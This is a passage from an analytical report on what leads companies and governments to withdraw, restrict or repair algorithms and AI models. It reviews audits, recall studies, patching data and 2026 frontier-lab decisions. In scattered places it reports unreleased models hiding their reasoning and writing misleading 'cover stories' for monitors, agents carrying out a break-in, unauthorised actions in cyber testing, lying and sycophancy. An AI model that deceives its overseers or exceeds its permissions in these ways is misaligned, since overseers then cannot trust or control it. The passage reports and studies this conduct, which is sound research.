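Amazon's error rate for 2017 is missing. If it was 55%, it fell by about 24 points without Amazon being named, and the estimated effect of naming would be close to zero. If it was already 31%, naming could account for the whole improvement at the other companies. The comparison also covered only five companies, and the researchers did not pick the two extra ones, Amazon and Kairos, at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos partly because it had already spoken publicly about the audit.

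Naming the companies probably had some effect, because IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. But IBM's repair was less complete than it claimed. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up study found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, which leaves out many of the difficult photographs.

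The companies had also improved their systems only on the task the audit tested. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

At the time, all three named companies revised their products and none withdrew them. In June 2020, after large protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its software until there was a federal law. In the terms used for AI models, IBM's decision was a withdrawal and the other two were restrictions. These decisions came more than two years after the audit, when the measured errors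 at IBM and Microsoft were smaller than in 2017, so the test results alone cannot explain the timing.

### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled, paused or banned, 33 of them in North America. They searched news and official documents and asked experts in several countries. More than half of the systems were in policing and law, and another 12 were for detecting fraud in welfare and benefits.

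The researchers then recorded which factors had contributed to each decision:

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
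| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, about 2.4 factors per system, so it is hard to separate their effects. Almost every case with a critical government review also had critical press coverage. The review may have led to the coverage, or the coverage to the review, or a serious fault may have caused both.

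Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans on face recognition or predictive policing, which are closer to cancellations than to causes of cancellation. Redden and colleagues classed the bans covering 18 of the 61 systems as pre-emptive, meaning that the public body had probably not used the technology. Public bodies cancelled 31 of the other 43 systems after they had come into use, nine after a pilot and three during development.

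Of the 31 systems cancelled after use began, 17 had faced critical media coverage and 18 a government review or legal challenge. Criticism could take a long time to have an effect. Australia's "robodebt" system, which matched records to identify supposed benefit overpayments and wrongly accused thousands of people, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate a predictive policing system during a trial, and their review contributed to the state's decision not to adopt the system.

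### Forty contested algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 algorithms that critics wanted stopped. Unlike a list of cancelled systems, it includes some that survived. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. The team built a timeline for each one from news articles, court documents and other public sources, and then looked for patterns.

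They divide the process into six phases. In *discovery*, people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh, for example, had experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out. In *diagnosis*, critics gather evidence by testing the system or finding out how its owner designed and chose it. Legal aid groups in Missouri worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the care of 1,200 patients.

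*Dissemination* means spreading the criticism through the press, social media or protests. In *dialogue*, the owner answers its critics or refuses to. When an Instagram user posted harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.

In the *decision* phase, the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature shuts it down. Epic's overhaul of its sepsis model counts as a repair. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, though few explained their reasons publicly. The last phase, *death*, covers what happens afterwards. British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned, but most owners never reviewed past decisions. A company can also sell the same product elsewhere. One month after Los Angeles police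 stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing tool, its maker renamed itself Geolitica.

The phases can repeat, overlap or be missing altogether. They describe how campaigns went and don't predict how the next one will end. For that, Johnson and colleagues compared systems that fell within days with systems that took months or years, and arrived at seven factors:

- Users or subjects: consumer products fell faster than systems used on people who might not know about them, because customers can see a fault and complain.
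- Value proposition: this is what the owner wants from the system, such as lower spending on care. When the owner said so openly, critics could sometimes campaign successfully against the aim itself.
- Dependencies: owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot easily, but officials who lost a benefits algorithm had to find another way to assess everyone.
- Public notice: some owners who announced their plans early gave them up before the system could do any harm.
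- Access for auditors: independent tests often triggered a decision to abandon, but outsiders could test some systems much more easily than others.
- Visible criticism: Oregon halted a four-year pilot of a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it.
- Law and oversight: explicit bans took much less time than lawsuits under existing laws. Lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and over $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over a home care algorithm.

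These factors are plausible, but the evidence for them is qualitative. The researchers compared timelines but did not estimate how much each factor changes the chance of abandonment. That would have been very hard with 40 cases and seven factors, particularly since the factors tend to occur together. For example, a consumer chatbot is usually visible, easy to test and separate from other systems, so any of these traits could explain why it was abandoned quickly. Several of the factors also concern how long abandonment took, and a factor that slows abandonment may not make it less likely.

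Johnson and colleagues warn that their account may not fit recent general-purpose AI, but it does fit OpenAI's quick reversal of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a consumer product whose fault users could easily see.

### Why a list of cancelled systems cannot give the chance of cancellation

It is tempting to read the 24 media investigations among the 61 cancelled systems as evidence that press criticism gets systems cancelled. That would require knowing how often the press criticised systems that stayed in use. The two percentages are linked by Bayes' rule:

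P(cancelled | criticised) = P(criticised | cancelled) × P(cancelled) / P(criticised)

The study by Redden and colleagues gives only the first term on the right, 24/61 or about 39%. Estimating the other two requires a list of all government systems, including those that were never cancelled, and most governments in the study published no such list.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a researcher finds 60 cancelled systems, of which the press had criticised 24. The same 60 could come from either of two countries:

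| | Cancelled | Still in use, country A | Chance of cancellation, A | Still in use, country B | Chance of cancellation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press criticised it | 24 | 76 | 24% | 376 | 6% |
| Press did not | 36 | 864 | 4% | 564 | 6% |

In country A, a criticised system is six times as likely to be cancelled as any other, while in country B criticism makes no difference. Someone who collects only cancelled systems gets the same numbers, 24 and 36, in both countries, and so cannot use them to tell the two countries apart.

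The way researchers find cases makes the problem worse. Redden and colleagues searched media reports, and Johnson and colleagues used databases of AI incidents and web searches. A system that an agency dropped quietly is less likely to appear in these sources, so press coverage will look more common among cancelled systems than it is.

This study includes systems that survived, but its 24 abandoned systems out of 40 are not a base rate either, and they don't show that a contested algorithm has a 60% chance of being abandoned. Johnson and colleagues chose cases to cover different fields, picked those with enough public documents, and stopped adding cases when they found no new themes. A different choice of equally good cases could have produced 15 abandonments or 30. The researchers also counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. PredPol counts because some cities cancelled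 their contracts, although dozens of others still had one.

Any list of frontier AI cases drawn from the news would leave out models that companies dropped without telling anyone and bad results that they received and ignored. GPT-6.1 Astra is on such a list because OpenAI talked about the cancellation.

A proper count would start with every negative evaluation in a given period and follow each one for a fixed time. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a small study with roughly this design in a very different field. Researchers found 88 scientific articles that cited retracted papers and emailed their authors. Only 44 authors replied and 11 made a correction, which is 12.5% of those notified. The researchers could calculate this rate because they also counted the authors who made no correction. The rate doesn't carry over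 to AI, since a stray citation is much less serious than an unsafe model.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, so researchers can start from it and see which devices manufacturers later recalled. Studies of government algorithms lack such a list. An FDA recall can be either a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market, so it covers both revision and withdrawal.

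*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 events. Of these events, 43.4% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared the same way. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

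After the researchers adjusted for the device's age and medical field, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, though the department's spokesperson did not identify an error in them.

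Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that people are more likely to discover faults in widely used devices. Public companies made 98.7% of the recalled units, so they probably sell to many more hospitals. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

A later study found a weaker result on clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for many other characteristics. Devices with missing information about clinical studies then had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that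 their risk of recall at any given time was 39% higher. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still call this an increased risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

Their most useful figures concern devices with a known problem. They checked each device against the FDA's database of adverse event reports and against safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries:

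| Where the device was flagged | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Altogether, manufacturers recalled 21 of the 77 flagged devices (27%), about ten times the rate for the rest. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had never been flagged. Because of this selection problem, someone who looked only at the recalled devices would see that about half had no recorded warning and might wrongly conclude that warnings were useless.

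The tenfold difference probably overstates the effect of a warning. Manufacturers issue European safety notices to announce corrective action, so a notice may be part of the same response as the recall. Ren and colleagues also recorded whether a device had ever been flagged, even if the flag came after the recall. After adjustment, devices flagged in both sources had a hazard ratio of 2.77, with an interval from 0.87 to 14.28, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

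There is a more basic difficulty in applying these studies to failed AI tests. A device is recalled only if it has a fault that somebody finds, and if the manufacturer then acts:

P(recall) = P(someone finds a fault) × P(recall | someone has found a fault)

To judge AI developers, we mainly need the second probability. Missing clinical validation probably affects the first, because a company that tests a device properly can fix its faults before selling it. The validation result is therefore good evidence for testing early, but it doesn't show much about how companies react to bad news. The 27% is closer to the second probability, although many of the reported problems may have been too minor to justify a recall.

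### Software patches and retracted papers

Studies of software security start from flaws that researchers know about, so they measure the response more directly. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) examined whether companies fix a flaw sooner once the public knows about it. They combined records from the security database SecurityFocus and CERT/CC, a centre that takes reports of flaws and passes them to the companies responsible.

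They found that disclosure made a company about 2.4 times as likely to issue a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. That last result may reflect CERT/CC's good contacts with companies and the quality of its analysis, so a trusted intermediary may also speed up patching.

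This is the best evidence here that publicity changes what a company does, and it agrees with the Gender Shades follow-up. However, the outcome is repair rather than withdrawal, and the pressure is specific to security. Once a security flaw is public, criminals can use it, so each day without a patch puts customers in danger, whereas publishing the error rate of a face analysis product doesn't help anyone attack it. Disclosure can also do harm before the patch arrives, which is a reason to notify the company privately first, as the Gender Shades researchers did.

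*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) examines how news of a scientific paper's retraction spreads, not what leads to the retraction. It tests a prediction from an earlier computer model, that the news should travel further when the false finding is famous. In the model, people pass on news of a retraction mainly to those who already believe the finding, since nobody else has much use for it.

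One study matched 5,256 retracted papers to 651,829 others from the same year, journal and discipline with the same number of citations, and compared citations over the next five years. The most cited papers lost the most citations after retraction, and the differences between all the citation groups were statistically significant. This is partly because a paper with few citations has few to lose. The pattern was weaker in proportional terms. Papers with more than 30 citations lost a significantly larger share than those with one to eight, but papers with nine to 30 did not differ significantly from either group. Widely cited papers also got more attention in the news and on social media around the time of retraction.

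All of these papers had already been retracted, so "easier to retract" means that the retraction worked better once it happened. The study provides no evidence that journals are more likely to retract a famous paper. For AI, it is relevant to what happens after a withdrawal. If OpenAI withdraws a well-known model, most people who rely on it will find out. A small company that built its product on an obscure model, or on weights it downloaded a year ago, may never learn that the developer has withdrawn the model.

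### How the predictors compare

The table ranks the predictors by the strength of the evidence. The first four come from studies with some comparison group, and the rest come from collections of cases.

| Predictor | Best evidence | What it predicts | Does it carry over to frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of a specific fault | Arora and colleagues; Raji and Buolamwini | Faster repair | Yes for holes in safeguards, less for faults with no quick fix |
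| Reports of problems in use | 27% of flagged devices recalled, 2.7% of others (Ren and colleagues) | Recall | Probably |
| No validation before release | Odds ratio 2.8 (Lee and colleagues), but weaker in Ren and colleagues | Later recall | Partly |
| Publicly traded company | Odds ratio 5.9 (Lee and colleagues) | Recall | No |
| Law or regulator that can force a stop | Redden and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues | Withdrawal or restriction | Yes, where such a power exists |
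| Few dependencies | Johnson and colleagues | Withdrawal | Probably |
| Press coverage and protest | Redden and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues | Withdrawal | Uncertain |

The lessons of software disclosure apply best to AI faults that resemble software flaws. A jailbreak is specific and repeatable, and anyone who reads about it can use it, so the model's developer has the same reason as a software vendor to fix it quickly. Developers sometimes act quickly without publicity, as OpenAI did when it repaired ChatGPT Agent. Disclosure helps less when a model tends to deceive or exceed its instructions. OpenAI had no patch ready for this behavior in GPT-6.1 Astra, and publishing the test results sooner would not have produced one.

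The GPT-4o reversal followed public complaints, which is consistent with the device data, but it is a single case. Nobody can calculate a rate like the one for medical devices, because the AI incident databases don't list the models that had no incident.

The finding on missing validation applies only partly to frontier developers, who test their models heavily but not for everything, sycophancy being one example. The finding on public companies is of little use here because there are only a handful of frontier developers and nobody knows why public companies had more recalls.

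The ranking slightly understates the effect of legal power. When a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using a system for detecting benefits fraud, the order was clearly the reason it stopped. But the case collections can't show what share of legal challenges succeed, and the successful ones often took years.

Dependencies probably matter for AI companies too. The text detector that OpenAI withdrew, for example, was a stand-alone tool. The evidence on press coverage is the weakest, because researchers found many of their cases through the press. Coverage may also matter less to a company that earns money from the product than to a public agency, which answers to voters and loses no sales by cancelling a system.

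## Commercial and internal pressures at leading AI companies

An AI company deciding whether to withdraw a model has to consider the sales it could lose, its competitors, its investors and its staff, who may disagree about how dangerous the model is. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors matters at a frontier developer. The evidence consists of the cases in earlier sections and the documents and reporting around Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026. For almost every factor, there is at least one case that is evidence against its influence.

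### Revenue and fixed costs

Withdrawing a model that earns money is expensive because the company must still pay most of its bills. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned potential investors in its prospectus that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that the company owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of it. Spread evenly, that is $45 to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

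Anthropic could survive a temporary withdrawal. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, enough to cover those payments alone for at least two years. But a long suspension of its main models would be serious, and two business customers bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

If revenue matters most, companies should give up unreleased models and free tools more readily than established products. The evidence mostly fits this prediction. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and the sexual-content mode before anyone had paid for them, and its text detector was free. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits less neatly, because OpenAI withdrew it within days even though it was live in the company's main product and users were returning more often. But subscribers still had ChatGPT, so OpenAI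 gave up an expected gain and very little existing income. Anthropic told investors that it too might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

### Users who are attached to a model

The New Republic quotes Anthropic's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who enjoy Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. A company that upsets these users may lose their subscriptions and, later, business customers.

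Users' attachment should therefore make a company keep a faulty model, especially when the fault is part of what people like. The best example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back in August 2025. OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT six months later, despite its remaining admirers, once few users chose it. Microsoft gradually relaxed its limit on the length of Bing conversations after users asked for longer ones. In these cases attachment delayed or softened the company's response but did not prevent it.

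### Competitors and substitutes

A delay hurts a company more when a rival is about to release something better. Amodei argues that Anthropic's six-week training delay is very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If competition is the deciding factor, a company would be expected to slow down mainly when it is ahead or when its rivals are slowing too.

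Anthropic's delay fits both conditions. Its growth had slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz thought that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had put it back in the lead. OpenAI had also lost time to its own pauses. August 2026 fits less well, because OpenAI risked losing ground to a rival that had publicly promised to carry on. OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work only days after Anthropic had said it didn't need to, while both companies were preparing for expected stock listings, as Axios reported.

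Competition can also encourage caution. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This is his recollection, and it makes his company look good, but OpenAI did promise outside evaluators "employee-like access" in the same month as Anthropic. The effect should be strongest for practices that job applicants can see, and much weaker for a bad test result that nobody outside the company knows about.

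A company loses less business by withdrawing a model when customers can move to another of its models. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and it had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to in April 2025. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but enough customers rejected GPT-5 that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. A substitute helps only if customers accept it, and the company may not know whether they will until it tries.

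### Investors and the November 2026 listing

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model. The company's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The delay is evidence against the common claim that a company with shareholders cannot slow down because any delay costs them money.

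Anthropic's announcement that it was delaying the training of its latest AI model came at a bad time for shareholders. Scripps News reports that the company reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had since settled at about $1.3 trillion. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This contradicts the simple claim that a newly listed company can't announce a delay without its share price collapsing.

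The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. The delay moved the start of training from November to January, and an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned it to Axios by 24 November. The company may well have decided on the delay before it had any public shareholders, in which case it was under pressure from the stock market only when it announced the delay.

The share price is not good evidence that investors welcomed the delay, either. On 24 November, the day Axios reported the delay, the shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Axios mentioned the delay in passing, in an article about staff who feared the company's own models. Other news was moving AI shares at the time, so neither the fall nor the later rise shows what investors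 thought of the delay.

Anthropic's shareholders also have unusually little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many shares the public buys. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, generally elects a majority of the board. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders have "zero voice" in how the company is run. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which makes staff poorer and makes it harder to raise money, but Anthropic had plenty of cash.

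It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Its existing models stayed on sale, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't check this. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects. That would be a real sacrifice, but it too is known only from Amodei's essay.

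Anthropic's postponed launches are probably better evidence than its training delay, because postponing them cost it sales. Amodei called these delays "costly", and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that they happened because safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. This sounds like a response to a bad test result, but the article names no model or test.

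Investors seem to have put some pressure on Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report in The Information that some of them wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would take in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. If he is right, the company did more a month later than it had led investors to expect. A harder case would be a company with less cash, ordinary voting shares and a model already on sale that had failed a test.

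### Who can stop a release, and on what grounds

A safety team that can block launches should lead to more cancelled launches than one that can only advise, but only if the company respects that power. Microsoft had a joint board with OpenAI to review powerful models, but went ahead with its Bing trial in India without it. New Mexico alleges that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned against them.

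GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the idea that a veto over executives predicts withdrawal, because OpenAI stopped the launch even though its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. But a veto matters only when executives are unwilling to cancel a launch, and outsiders seldom see those disputes.

Anthropic's trust has more formal power than most safety bodies because it elects directors. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he sees it as a good governance body rather than a safety body. In the cases covered here, the trust never stopped a release against management's wishes. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release.

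A pass mark set in advance should leave a company less room for judgement. It seems to have helped with GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI had already defined "Critical" cyber capability and acted when it could no longer rule it out. But xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's published threshold for lying, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update without having any pass mark for sycophancy. Companies can also revise their pass marks. In August 2026, while the Critical threshold was delaying Astra, OpenAI told Axios that it was rewriting the framework that contained it, most of which dated from 2023.

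Testers who have little time find fewer faults, so short tests should lead to fewer withdrawals before launch and more faults discovered afterwards. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could draw no firm conclusion about its behaviour. The problem may get worse as models improve faster. METR estimates, according to WPXI, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged to investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

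More testing time helps only if developers wait for the results before deciding whether to release a model. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 early enough for Anthropic to repair it, but Anthropic launched the repaired model before Apollo had tested it again. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about the August pause. She wrote on X that what matters is whether developers take enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, not whether they wait for a fixed period.

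### Staff objections and the Axios report

Employees often notice problems first, so a company where they can object without risking their careers should hear about more faults in time. The fullest account of such objections is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

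According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult and sometimes impossible to control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and employees feared executives would put profit before safety.

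OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins during training, and that it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. IBTimes UK notes that the report includes no answer from executives to the specific charge about profit.

The technical claims have some support on the record. OpenAI published the finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less informative, and Altman told a newsletter in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that their aims departed from what the company intended. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The claims about executives' motives and about how many employees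 are worried, however, rest only on unnamed sources. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the staff, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September. The sources are probably not typical, because contented employees have less reason to talk to a journalist.

Mills also describes a debate about keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling only narrower products based on them. This would restrict the models rather than withdraw them, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's internal agents carried out. Business Today's summary of the same report adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use.

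Confidentiality agreements would also explain why the sources stayed anonymous, so their anonymity doesn't prove that objecting is unsafe. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It also requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper instead.

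Objections from staff also have to persuade the people who decide on a release. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns that its researchers had raised. Staff could evidently raise concerns both times, so their ability to do so can't alone explain why OpenAI listened only the second time.

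Staff can also leave. Axios listed several recent departures from OpenAI in August, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause. If so, skilled staff have bargaining power, although each departure leaves fewer people to object from inside the company.

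### Incidents, evaluators and liability

A public incident makes it riskier for a company to continue, because customers and politicians know about the fault and will blame the company if it recurs. An unnamed source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about safety. OpenAI's summer pauses support this. But a company can also respond strongly to an event that hardly anybody noticed, as OpenAI did in September when an agent questioned a public chatbot.

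Embedded evaluators should find problems earlier than outsiders who see only the finished model, and companies would find it harder to ignore results that an independent evaluator can publish. It is too soon to test this because OpenAI only named its evaluators in November. Government evaluators have a longer record. Their work has prompted many repairs to safeguards, but Axios reports that UK AISI documented 19 unauthorised actions by AI models during cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept Mythos in service. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside tests.

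Liability should make a company quicker to withdraw a model that could injure someone, because each further injury may bring another lawsuit. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT while facing lawsuits over suicides and delusions, but this is weak evidence because it had kept the model for more than five months after Adam Raine's parents sued. Lawsuits also give a company a reason to cite low usage when it withdraws a dangerous model, since admitting the danger would give evidence to the people suing it. Some withdrawals for safety reasons may therefore look like ordinary retirements.

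### Legal powers in force in December 2026

A regulator can make a developer act even when revenue and competition favour carrying on. X restricted Grok's image editing two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 under government pressure. Legal pressure doesn't guarantee a thorough repair, though, as X's first fix was incomplete.

Few laws let an authority stop a general-purpose model:

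| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fines for developers that break their own safety frameworks, but no power to block a release |
| Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusal |
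| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Ofcom can investigate and fine online services such as X |
| US federal review of new models | Voluntary | Companies decide whether to take part |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies promise to police themselves |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Proposal only | Would require testing by government or licensed bodies, and block models that pass set thresholds without matching safety improvements |

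The EU has the most direct power over models, but none of the withdrawals described in this report resulted from that power. No rule in force requires the full outside audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend. In the United States, the states have led on AI regulation so far, and politicians disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

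### Escalation of commitment and normalisation of deviance

Organisational researchers have two well-known explanations for why people continue with something that is going wrong. The first is *escalation of commitment*, which means continuing because of what one has already spent. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) asked business students to play executives investing research money in an invented company. Some chose which division to fund, and others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When the division did badly, the students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money in the next round than those who had inherited the choice.

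An AI company will probably find a model hardest to cancel when its training was expensive and the executives who approved it also judge its test results. Keeping the model would be a mistake only if they did so because of money they cannot get back. They may be reasoning correctly if they keep it because they expect it to earn a lot in future. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason the executives had.

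The known cases give little support to the theory that heavy investment makes developers reluctant to withdraw a model or method. The Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders cut back the work after its own tests went badly. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, but kept the base model, so it wrote off only part of what it had spent. A fairer test would be a very expensive base model that turned out to be unusable.

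The sociologist Diane Vaughan described *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, the shuttle had come back safely, and they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Their idea of what was normal had changed, so nobody had to knowingly break a rule.

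In AI development, this theory predicts that small failures without serious consequences will make the next, slightly larger one easier to accept. OpenAI's re-test of its long-horizon model shows signs of this. The company rated a potentially disruptive command as low in severity because the command had failed by luck, which is much like judging a damaged seal by the safe landing. Monitors can also learn less from Astra's reasoning than before, and this carries the same danger because OpenAI has published no figure for how much further decline it would accept. OpenAI's broad pause in September counts against the theory, because the company treated a small failure as a serious warning.

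A change of management would help to distinguish the two theories. If people continue with a model because they are defending their own past decisions, a new executive with no stake in it should be more willing to cancel it. If the whole company has come to see the fault as normal, the new executive will probably learn the same standard from colleagues and change nothing. A company worried about escalation can therefore give the decision to someone who did not approve the project, while one worried about normalisation needs outsiders or a limit written before the failures began.

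### Comparing the cases

The table compares eleven decisions, with withdrawals listed first. "Published pass mark" means a published pass mark for the specific fault in question. The GPT-4o update appears twice because OpenAI made two opposite decisions about it.

| Decision | Response | Existing revenue at stake | Substitute ready | Published pass mark | Staff or testers objected | Public alarm first | Regulator or court involved |
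|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, after launch | Withdrawn | Little | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's text detector | Withdrawn | None | No | No | Not known | Not known | No |
| Sexual-content mode | Withdrawn before launch | None | No | No | Not known | Some | Not known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withdrawn before launch | None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, over other models | Hearing and lawsuit pending |
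| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed, then restricted | None | Yes | Yes | Not known | Yes, over other models | No |
| Bing chatbot | Restricted | Little | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok's image editing | Restricted | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Revised, then released | None | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
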